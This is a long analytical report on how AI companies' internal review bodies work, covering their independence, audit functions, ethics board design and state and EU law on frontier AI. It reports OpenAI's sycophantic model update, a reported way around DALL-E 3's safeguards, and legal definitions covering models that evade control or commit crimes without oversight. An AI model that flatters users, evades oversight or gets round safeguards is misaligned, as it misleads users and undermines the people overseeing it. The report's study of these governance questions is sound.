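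Afterwards OpenAI committed to blocking launches over a model's behaviour, including on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when the numbers look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to explain the known limitations of smaller updates. The first commitment matters most because it makes a tester's judgement a valid reason to stop a launch. OpenAI didn't say how many testers must have concerns to block a launch, or who weighs those concerns against the numbers. It also didn't say who made the April decision, attributing it only to "we".

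### A support ticket from an Israeli military address

An alleged breach of Google's AI Principles took place in customer support, which reviewers may never have examined. In July 2024, someone with an Israel Defense Forces (IDF) email address asked Google's cloud division for help making its Gemini model more reliable at identifying objects such as drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. Support staff made suggestions and ran internal tests, according to The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026).

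The newspaper relied on a complaint that a former Google employee had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in August 2025, along with internal documents. The name on the request matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company that the complaint describes as a military contractor. In 2024, Google's Principles still ruled out weapons and some surveillance, and the company had referred to them in its federal filings. The former employee therefore argues that Google misled investors.

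Google denies breaking its rules. A spokesperson said that staff had answered a general question with standard help-desk information, as they would for any customer. The account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, which in Google's view "makes any meaningful usage of AI impossible". That last claim is doubtful, because $200 a month could pay for the analysis of about 39 hours of drone video. The Post found that Google's video-analysis service tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes, which are included in that estimate, and then charges 15 cents a minute. The customer may have used a different service with other prices.

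The complaint has weaknesses too. It links the footage to operations in Gaza without specific evidence, and the customer eventually reported that the fault had resolved itself. Anyone can file a complaint with the SEC, and The Jerusalem Post notes that filing one does not automatically lead to an investigation.

The former employee called Google's ethics review "robust" and said that many of their projects had gone through it, but accused the company of a double standard over Israel and Gaza. A single support ticket can't prove a double standard, but it does show how a sensitive use can pass through a company without prompting a review. Google's reviewers look at papers, products and deals, while a help-desk employee sees a customer with a software fault and tries to fix it. The complaint alleges that one Google employee copied in on the request worked on the IDF's account, and that person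 was probably best placed to ask for a review. Staff also had commercial reasons not to slow things down. The Post reported in January 2025 that after the Hamas attack of October 2023, one employee warned colleagues that Israel's defence ministry might turn to Amazon if Google refused it more AI capacity.

### Copilot Designer and a complaint after launch

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft who was not a reviewer, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time. In March 2024, when the product was already on sale, he told CNBC that it produced violent and sexualised pictures in response to innocent requests, including sexualised women in pictures of car accidents. He said it would also draw teenagers with assault rifles.

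Jones had begun reporting problems internally in December 2023. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, whose DALL-E 3 model generated the images. When he published an open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, Microsoft's lawyers told him to take the letter down, and he did. He later wrote to US senators, the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer until it had better safeguards, or at least to rate the app as unsuitable for children.

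Microsoft told CNBC that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had set up internal channels for reporting them. OpenAI had said in January that a technique Jones reported for getting around DALL-E 3's safeguards did not bypass them. Within days of CNBC's report, Microsoft blocked some of the requests that had produced the pictures, but it kept Copilot Designer on sale. Jones had spent three months raising his concerns through official channels, apparently with less effect.

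This happened partly because the product already had users, as Google's older emotion-reading service did, so someone with a complaint had to find whoever could decide to withdraw it. Because two companies were involved, each could send Jones to the other. Microsoft has since opened a channel for concerns about its technology, Trusted Technology Review, which might have spared him some of the search, but the company does not appear to have said whether the people who run it can suspend a product.

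### Deciding that the usual review doesn't apply

In several of these disputes, people disagreed about whether a project needed the ordinary review at all. Gennai considered Bard an experiment, which in her view meant the launch decision was not up to the reviewers. Altman told Murati that GPT-4 Turbo was exempt. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be "fairly subtle", and Google regarded the request from the IDF address as a general question. Such judgements are often correct, since most updates are minor and most support tickets are harmless. But they take seconds to make and leave little for anyone to check, so they are a tempting way to avoid a review that might take weeks. Companies could make reviews harder to avoid by requiring someone outside the project team to grant each exemption in writing, with a reason. Murati did roughly that when she asked Kwon about the GPT-4 Turbo exemption.

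An exemption rule would not have given the people testing GPT-4o in May 2024 another week. They might have had one if the company had waited until the tests were finished to set a launch date.

Hardly anyone has a reason to talk about a review that goes smoothly, so these cases don't show that reviewers usually lose. The public learned that GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board only because Musk sued OpenAI over something else. People leaked documents, testified or complained because they thought something had gone wrong, and OpenAI explained its sycophantic update because millions of users had seen the result.

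If OpenAI had listened to its testers in April 2025 and shelved the update, users would never have known about it, because the company had not planned to announce it. A delay to Bard would have been visible, but Google would have had little reason to explain it. Microsoft's chatbot was already on the market, so reporters would probably have written that Google was falling further behind.

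## How independent are the reviewers?

Jen Gennai reportedly removed the advice to delay Bard, though she disputes that account. She was the reviewers' manager and worked in a different division from the people building the chatbot, so putting reviewers in a separate division isn't enough to make them independent. They also need to be able to reach an unwelcome conclusion and get it to whoever decides, without someone who wants the project to go ahead punishing them, withholding facts from them or rewriting their advice.

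### Six things to check

The easiest part of independence to check is who the reviewers report to. If their boss also sets the launch date, every delay they cause makes trouble for that boss. The chief operating officer of Google DeepMind co-chaired the RSC, so someone who helped run the laboratory also helped lead the evaluation of its projects.

It also matters who appoints and dismisses reviewers, because reviewers who could lose their posts over an unpopular decision will think about that before making it. Under the December 2023 version of OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership appointed the members of the Safety Advisory Group and could also reject the group's advice. In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, its Responsible Scaling Officer. A co-founder is hard to sideline, but Kaplan was also the chief science officer, with a large stake in the research under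 review.

Reviewers' pay is harder to check because the companies don't appear to publish how they set it. A bonus for shipping products on time would be an obvious conflict of interest. Shares are a milder one. Technology companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, so a successful launch can make employees richer, including the reviewers. If a company barred every shareholder from reviewing, as an IRB bars members with a conflicting interest, it might have no reviewers left. But it could at least avoid tying reviewers' bonuses and performance ratings to launches.

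Reviewers also need information that the project team hasn't selected for them. A committee that sees only a summary and slides may not notice problems, even if it is free to object to them. Full access would include the raw test results and the right to question engineers without their manager present.

Outside members have less to lose by objecting, because their careers don't depend on the company. None of the internal committees at Google, Microsoft or OpenAI is publicly known to have a voting member from outside. DeepMind's outside experts on AlphaFold had real influence, but they were advisers the company chose to consult.

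Finally, reviewers need a way to reach the board of directors without going through the executives they may be complaining about. Microsoft's responsible AI leaders report regularly to a board committee, and Anthropic sends its directors the internal feedback on each Risk Report. At OpenAI, executives brief the board's Safety and Security Committee, so the directors first hear the executives' account of what the reviewers thought.

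The companies' frontier safety frameworks contain few of these protections. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and only Anthropic documented a similar post. The median for risk governance as a whole was 20%, but a company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 75%. The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with strong reviewers but a vague framework would score badly. Several of the frameworks have also changed since.

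### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide these jobs using a model called the three lines of defence. In a bank, the first line is the loan officer, who decides whether to lend and is responsible if the loan goes bad. The second line is a risk department, which sets limits, gives advice and challenges loans that look doubtful. The third line is the internal auditors, who later check files to see whether the risk department challenged doubtful loans, and report what they find to the directors.

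Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). The first line runs from research leads and product managers up to the executives in charge of research or products. The second is risk, legal and compliance staff. Ethics and safety teams could also fill this role, but Schuett noted that they rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management. He thought companies should generally avoid giving them second-line work.

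The companies haven't described their review bodies in these terms, so the placements below are inferences from their published powers.

| Review body | Closest line | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's automated product review | First | The project team answers the questions and confirms that it has met the requirements |
| Google's AI Principles reviewers | Second | Executives took over some decisions |
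| Google DeepMind's RSC | Second | An executive who helped run the laboratory co-chaired it |
| Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team | Second | Its power to refuse a project is unclear |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Second | Its members also lead other parts of the company |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Second | The officer shares the final decision with the chief executive |
| Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | First, probably | It approves releases, but its membership is not public |
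| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | None; it belongs to the board | It relies on executives for much of its information |

Nobody in the table does the work of the third line. Most large technology companies have internal auditors, but according to Schuett they often neglect AI's risks to society. Auditors at Google or Microsoft may now check a sample of AI reviews every year without the companies ever having mentioned it. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, though, seven of the 12 frameworks scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

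One criticism of the model is that adding more checkers can lead each of them to assume that another has caught the problem, as may have happened with Meta's chatbot rules. Another is that the second line may not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it, and it often lacks the expertise to argue back. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerned internal audit alone, and included a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany. Managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of units that had not been audited, but this doesn't show that the risk itself fell further. The model is therefore more useful for identifying a missing role than for showing that filling it will help.

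### The case for internal audit

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that developers should fill the third line with an internal audit team that answers to the directors, usually through their audit committee, and is organisationally separate from senior management. The head of internal audit tells the directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's report to them on how large the risks are.

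The argument starts with the directors, who are responsible for overseeing risk. Most of them work part-time and learn about the company from executives, who may tell the directors what they want to hear. OpenAI's directors had roughly this problem in 2022 and 2023, when they struggled to find out which GPT-4 features the joint safety board had approved. Schuett does not claim that auditors would have prevented the crisis that followed, but they could have looked up the approvals without asking the chief executive.

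Auditors could also check whether a company keeps the promises in its safety framework. Keeping a promise to pause is extremely expensive, so the people involved have a strong reason to decide that the safeguards are adequate. Auditors could attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to see whether people reached that conclusion before they had the evidence. An engineer might also be safer reporting a concern to auditors than to their own manager, although auditors don't typically take such reports.

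*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three things auditors could examine: the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), or the company's governance (including release decisions, escalation and overrides). Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce specialists and slows releases, and the findings go out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards. Auditing governance is cheaper, and the findings stay valid longer because decision rules change less often than models do.

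Governance is the obvious place to begin auditing project-level review. In Bard's case, an auditor could compare the reviewers' draft with the version that reached the executives and ask who had changed it and why, without having to judge whether Bard was safe. An auditor could also take 50 projects that reviewers had approved with conditions and check whether the finished products met those conditions.

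Auditors will do a better job if they can read code, logs and unreleased test results, but each additional person with access might leak them. Gomez and colleagues consider giving auditors different levels of access, or letting them inspect sensitive material only in a secure room. They favour a team with an internal head and outside specialists for work that needs them.

Schuett accepts that auditors add friction, that few people understand both auditing and AI, and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors. He responds to the concern about friction by arguing that delay can be in a company's own interest, and points out that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is vivid but slightly weak, because auditors checking a company's review process might easily have missed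 a factual error in a demonstration.

### How to design an ethics board

Internal auditors check completed reviews, but a company can also change who makes the decisions. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five choices a company faces if it wants a board to promote ethical behaviour.

The first is what the board is for. It could advise the directors, oversee releases and publications, help assess risks, check the company's risk management, interpret its ethical principles or protect whistleblowers. One board could do several of these, but they require different skills. People who are good at deciding whether a drone contract fits a principle may be bad at checking a company's risk controls.

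Reviewers' independence also depends on legal structure. The members of an internal board are employees, so they know how the company works and whom to ask, but the company can disband the board at any time. An external board is a separate organisation whose contract with the company can make its decisions legally binding. Even then, the board couldn't physically stop a launch, but a company that ignored its decision would be in breach of contract and might have to pay a penalty. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept such an arrangement.

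Membership is the third choice. Whoever picks the first members can shape the board for years. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee should often pick them, that the board should then choose its own successors, and that the company should not be able to remove members because of their decisions. Members can work full-time or meet only a few times a year. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, held two official meetings a year with its AI ethics board and paid members $5,000 annually plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. Two meetings a year may be enough to advise on general policy, but would not be enough to review a company's launches.

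The fourth choice covers how the board votes and whether its decisions are binding. A board that needs a large majority, or most of its members present, may be unable to act, and one that can't meet at short notice will miss emergencies. If the board deadlocks, the launch goes ahead unless the company needs the board's approval.

The last choice is how to fund the board. A company that pays a board directly can threaten to stop. Meta reduced this problem by funding a trust several years in advance for its Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. The board had 22 members and a budget of $20 million a year when Schuett and colleagues wrote. But it rules on individual posts, usually after the harm or mistake has happened. Meta gives up much less by letting outsiders restore a deleted photograph than it would by letting them block a new product.

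Outside board members without a vote can still resign in public. In June 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the 11 members resigned. Axon paused the project. The resignations presumably hurt the company, but they ended the board's usefulness, so members can apply this kind of pressure only once.

### Google's reviewers keep moving

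When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly agreed to the founders' request for an ethics board. In 2017 the Guardian reported that neither company would say who sat on the board or what it discussed. The board might still have been independent, but outsiders had no way to check. DeepMind also spent years negotiating for more autonomy, and one idea was to make the laboratory a nonprofit. In 2021 The Verge, citing Parmy Olson of the Wall Street Journal, reported that Google had rejected the request and ended the talks.

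Google publicly sought outside advice through its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. It announced the council's eight members on 26 March 2019 and planned four meetings a year, with a published summary of the discussions. Employees objected to two of the members, especially Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

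The council never reviewed anything, so its failure isn't evidence about whether outside reviewers make good decisions. It supports the advice of Schuett and colleagues to take care over the first appointments. Google said it would find other ways to get outside opinions. It has since consulted experts on particular projects but does not appear to have created another standing council of outsiders for AI.

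In 2022 RESIN, the team that ran Google's AI Principles reviews, moved into the compliance office. According to OODA Loop, that office was part of Google's global affairs division. Compliance is a sensible place for reviewers in some ways, because its staff are supposed to enforce rules and don't build products. But global affairs deals with governments and public policy, which gives it an interest in avoiding embarrassment. Avoiding embarrassment and preventing harm often lead to the same decision, but not when the harm is unlikely to become public.

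RESIN stayed there for about two years. In January 2024, the month Sundar Pichai put responsible AI first among Google's priorities for the year, the company split the team and moved most of it to trust and safety. In April, Google announced that it was moving other responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind. Google's *Building for our AI future* explains that the company wanted these teams "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled" and expected the changes to make responsibilities clearer.

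In 2026 Google decided to move people in the opposite direction, transferring roughly 90 staff from DeepMind to global affairs. They tested models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and studied how chatbots affect people psychologically. It is unclear how many of them had joined DeepMind in the 2024 move. Blueprint for Free Speech, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that team members feared for the independence of their research and expected to no longer know what Gemini's developers were doing. Without that knowledge, they might not know which questions to investigate. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and the company refused.

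Google's stated aim of bringing its responsibility teams closer together is reasonable, because small teams in different divisions can duplicate work or miss a risk that each thinks belongs to another. But in 2024 the company thought safety staff worked best near the people building the models, and it has not explained what changed.

The transfer may even have strengthened one part of the reviewers' independence. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's new head, oversees Gemini model development and the Gemini app, according to 9to5Google (2026). Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that he had been more formally involved in recent model releases than his predecessor, Demis Hassabis, and that the changes came with pressure to move faster. If the responsibility staff had stayed, they would have worked under the executive whose releases they were testing. In global affairs they have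 a different boss, but that boss's division lobbies governments for the company, and the staff may see less of the work.

Their access to information is probably the more serious loss. Testers with an awkward boss can still find and record a dangerous capability, but not in a model they don't know exists. Google could fix this by guaranteeing the team access to models under development, and it may have done so privately. The company restricted its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, to vetted users a month after the transfer was due. This suggests that Google was still cautious after the move, but it doesn't show that the transferred team had any part in the decision.

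### Microsoft closes its Ethics and Society team

Microsoft eliminated its Ethics and Society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The team had about 30 people in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. In March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the rest during company-wide cuts of 10,000 jobs.

In a recording of the October meeting that Platformer obtained, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, told the team that Microsoft's top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined because the pressure would remain the same. He also said the work was moving into individual product teams. Microsoft told Platformer that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible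 AI in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI.

Microsoft's layoffs left the Office of Responsible AI and its Sensitive Uses reviewers in place but removed people who helped product teams before a review. Former team members described their job as showing colleagues what the Office's general rules meant for their own designs. Without that help, reviewers probably see more proposals with problems that teams could have fixed months earlier, when the design was easier to change.

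In their reorganisations, Google could move its reviewers and Microsoft could dismiss its ethics staff without asking anyone outside management. A board with its own contract or a trust fund would have been harder to reorganise.

### What people who do this work tell researchers

Academic studies give a wider view than a few famous disputes, but a less specific one because their participants are anonymous. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed Silicon Valley employees whose job was to "own" ethics, meaning to coordinate it across the business. They found that these employees had to work within beliefs their companies already held: that talented engineers can judge ethical questions for themselves, that problems have technical solutions, and that the market decides what is worth doing. These beliefs limit reviewers in ways that don't appear on an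 organisation chart. A reviewer may be free to warn that a product will lose the company customers but have no influence when objecting that it is wrong.

*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), by Bogdana Rakova and three colleagues, is based on semi-structured interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organisations on four continents about how companies organise responsible AI work. Much of the work began only after bad publicity or pressure from a regulator. Companies often didn't measure or reward it, so people did it on top of the job that determined their promotion. A reviewer in that position who spends an extra week on a difficult case has less time for the work that counts towards promotion.

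*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin, Andrew Smart and Riitta Katila, has the clearest evidence on independence. It draws on interviews with about two dozen technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, and to express ethical concerns as the kind of numbers their managers used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they depended on. Raising a concern was therefore a personal risk, particularly for people from marginalised groups. Google's moves in 2022, 2024 and 2026 were similar reorganisations.

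Wesley Deng, Solon Barocas and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan interviewed 25 computing researchers at different companies for a 2025 paper on how industry researchers assess the possible harm from their own work. They then designed an impact assessment form with these researchers and 16 people experienced in such assessments, tested it with 15 research interns, and found both strengths and weaknesses. A good form can help a project team notice a problem, but the team still decides what to write on the form. Two of the three authors worked at Microsoft Research, which may have helped them reach participants.

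Another recent study, *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), followed governance and project meetings at one technology organisation that wanted all its staff to adopt responsible AI (RAI) procedures. It also drew on informal conversations with developers and formal interviews with two supporters of the programme and three data scientists. Practitioners felt that the procedures had little to do with them, which may be a bigger obstacle than a poor form. If a project team decides that a review doesn't apply to its model, the reviewers' independence makes no difference.

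*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of such research, recommends that companies give responsible AI work clear owners, resources and explicit authority to make decisions. It also recommends making this work part of ordinary product development, so that staff don't treat it as an extra layer of compliance. The two recommendations can conflict, since a reviewer who is part of product development has more reason to avoid delaying it.

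These studies agree closely, but they can't show how common the problems are. Researchers find participants through personal contacts and professional networks, and frustrated people may be more eager to talk. If 20 of 25 interviewees complain about launch pressure, that doesn't mean 80% of reviewers feel it. The samples also include few executives who overruled a reviewer, and those executives might describe the same dispute as the reviewer's overreaction. Because the companies are usually anonymous, readers can't compare firms where reviewers report to the board with firms where they report to a product manager, and a company would need that comparison before deciding where to put its own reviewers. Most of the interviews also took place before companies set up their current committees for frontier models.

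### Would reviewers do better inside the product organisation?

Many managers would say that concern about separating reviewers from project teams is misplaced. Reviewers who work beside a team hear about a feature when it is still a sketch, understand the code, and have the engineers' trust. A distant committee gets a form two weeks before launch, asks questions everyone on the team can already answer, and annoys people into avoiding it next time.

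There is good evidence that reviewers benefit from being close to the teams they review. Schuett and colleagues list better access to information as the main advantage of an internal board. DeepMind's responsibility staff wanted to stay close to the Gemini developers and thought losing this contact would make them less independent. Smart Impression, Microsoft's radiology tool, gained several safeguards because the Sensitive Uses team worked with the project team before release.

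Being close to the work helps reviewers find a problem, but they also have to persuade someone to act on it. Suppose reviewers inside the product organisation notice 80% of serious problems and persuade someone to act on half of those, so they stop 40%. A separate group might notice only 50% but get action on 80% of those, which would also stop 40%. The numbers are invented, but they show why neither arrangement is obviously better. If a company used both groups and their failures were independent, together they would stop 64%. In practice the figure would be lower, because the separate group would learn much of what it knows from the product reviewers.

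The public disputes suggest that companies often don't act on reviewers' advice. OpenAI launched its April 2025 update even though some testers who had used it themselves thought it felt slightly off. The people who wanted to delay Bard worked in another division, and they didn't succeed either.

A company can have different people advise on projects and review them. An adviser embedded in the product team can help redesign a feature early on. Someone with a different boss can then decide whether to approve it, using the adviser's notes as well as the team's form. Microsoft comes fairly close to this with its Responsible AI Champs in the business and its central Sensitive Uses team.

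An easier change would help whichever part of the company the reviewers report to. They could send their written recommendation directly to the executives who make the decision, and a manager who disagreed could attach a separate note. Google's executives might still have launched Bard in March 2023, but they would have read both opinions first.

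## Does any law require these reviews?

No general law in force in the United States requires an AI company to have a review body for its models, or to obey one. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the companies decide what their reviews consist of. In the European Union, companies that sign a voluntary code commit to releasing a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. China goes further, because companies doing certain AI work there need approval from an ethics committee. (Meta's settlement with the Federal Trade Commission does require reviews, but only for privacy, and the IRB rules cover only certain studies of people.)

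| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice | China: ethics review measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, since January 2026 | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026 | Yes: general measures since December 2023, AI measures issued on trial in 2026 |
| Review body | Not required | Not required | No committee, but signatories assign set responsibilities | Required for sensitive work |
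| Review step | The framework must describe one | The framework must describe one "in detail" | Signatories judge whether the risks are acceptable | Committee approval before work starts |
| Published description | Yes | Yes | A summary, where needed to manage the risks | Registration with the state instead |
| Reports to the state | Summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents | The same, plus a disclosure statement | Framework, a report on each model, serious incidents | Yearly report on the committee's work |
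| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No fixed fine; penalties under other laws |

### California lets companies write the rule

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a broader bill. Most of its requirements apply to companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

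According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each of these companies must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. One is "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Another is internal governance to ensure the company follows its own processes. The mention of internal use is welcome because it would cover a model like Anthropic's unreleased Model 2.

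These passages assume that some review takes place but don't require any particular kind. A company could apparently comply by writing that its chief executive reads the test results before each launch. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California faces. The state lets companies design their own risk management because they have much of the expertise, and relies on government bodies to check their claims.

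AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can keep up. That is a good reason to keep particular safety tests out of law, but a weaker reason against requiring companies to name the person or committee that can stop a release, since that information doesn't go out of date when models improve.

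The strongest part of SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. A company breaks the law if it skips a committee approval that its framework requires before release, but the chief executive can legally ignore the committee if the framework leaves the decision to the chief executive. Every specific promise adds legal risk, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. For example, Google's framework leaves decisions to an unnamed "governance function", so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that Google had used the wrong group.

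Companies can also change their frameworks, but they must publish any materially modified version, with a justification, within 30 days. SB 53 has no waiting period, so a company could perhaps drop a committee's veto one day, release the model the next and publish the change weeks later, though the state might argue that the published version still applied. Breaking a rule that appears only in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy might not violate the duty to follow the published framework, because Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for legal requirements.

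When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can contain all of this. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. The law does not expressly require a company to disclose that its reviewers disagreed with a decision.

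SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Google's refusal of a lending project, Microsoft's conditions on voice imitation and Meta's chatbot rules for children all concerned other harms. The definition also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so it would not cover the Pentagon's lawful uses of Gemini.

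Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but most categories of incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, considered this a mistake.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late changes to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties. A single fine would do little to deter a company that expects to earn far more than that from an early launch, although a public lawsuit over safety might deter it more.

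### Which employees can report a decision safely?

Reviewers who are overruled inside a company in California can report their concerns to the state. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and a member of a safety committee would almost certainly qualify. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act.

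The company may not retaliate against employees who report concerns or use a contract to stop them from reporting. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a retaliatory act such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a concern monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They don't have to share them with an officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. This gives reviewers a route to the board that doesn't depend on the chief executive, at least for catastrophic risks.

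*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted. The legislature's analysis confirms that lawmakers removed contractors from coverage, which is a serious gap if a company hires contractors to test its models. The protections for full-time reviewers are fairly good, so "illusion" is too strong a word in their case.

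Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report violations of the law. An engineer outside the safety team who thinks a legal release is dangerous has much less protection. SB 53's new protections also don't cover someone who goes to a newspaper, which is how several of the disputes at Google and Meta became public.

### New York copies California, and Illinois adds auditors

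New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with lawmakers, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It repeats most of SB 53 almost word for word, including the passages on internal governance and on reviewing safeguards before release.

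New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it, so a sentence about the chief executive reading test results might not be enough in New York. The New York Act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, and which could perhaps require companies to name whoever approves their releases. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days, file a disclosure statement every two years, and pay for the office's work.

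The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. New York's general labour law protects employees who report dangers to public health or safety, but the Act doesn't require the anonymous channel or the quarterly reports to directors that California requires.

Illinois adopted a similar law in July 2026, becoming the first state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also protects whistleblowers and creates confidential reporting channels (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Those protections start in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

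An auditor checking compliance could ask for a committee's minutes and compare them with the company's published framework, which is close to the internal audit that Schuett recommends. However, the audit will be only as demanding as the framework. California has since passed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that set up a state-recognised system for auditing AI, including independent verification organisations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

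Congress could override all of these state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 proposed setting state laws aside for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override them, but it would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). No state law gives officials that blocking power, and warnings from a company's own reviewers might carry more weight if a regulator could act on them. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December.

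### The European code divides up responsibility

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would be $300 million.

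The AI Act doesn't require a review committee. The details of governance are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't sign have to show it by other means. The Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act.

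The Safety and Security chapter is closer to the three lines of defence than any of the American laws are. The executives and staff who run the work are responsible for managing its risks. At least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and should not also be in charge of research or products. Someone such as the head of internal audit provides assurance that the process works, and a board committee or another independent body oversees all of this. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who held both kinds of post in 2024, would not seem to qualify for the monitoring role.

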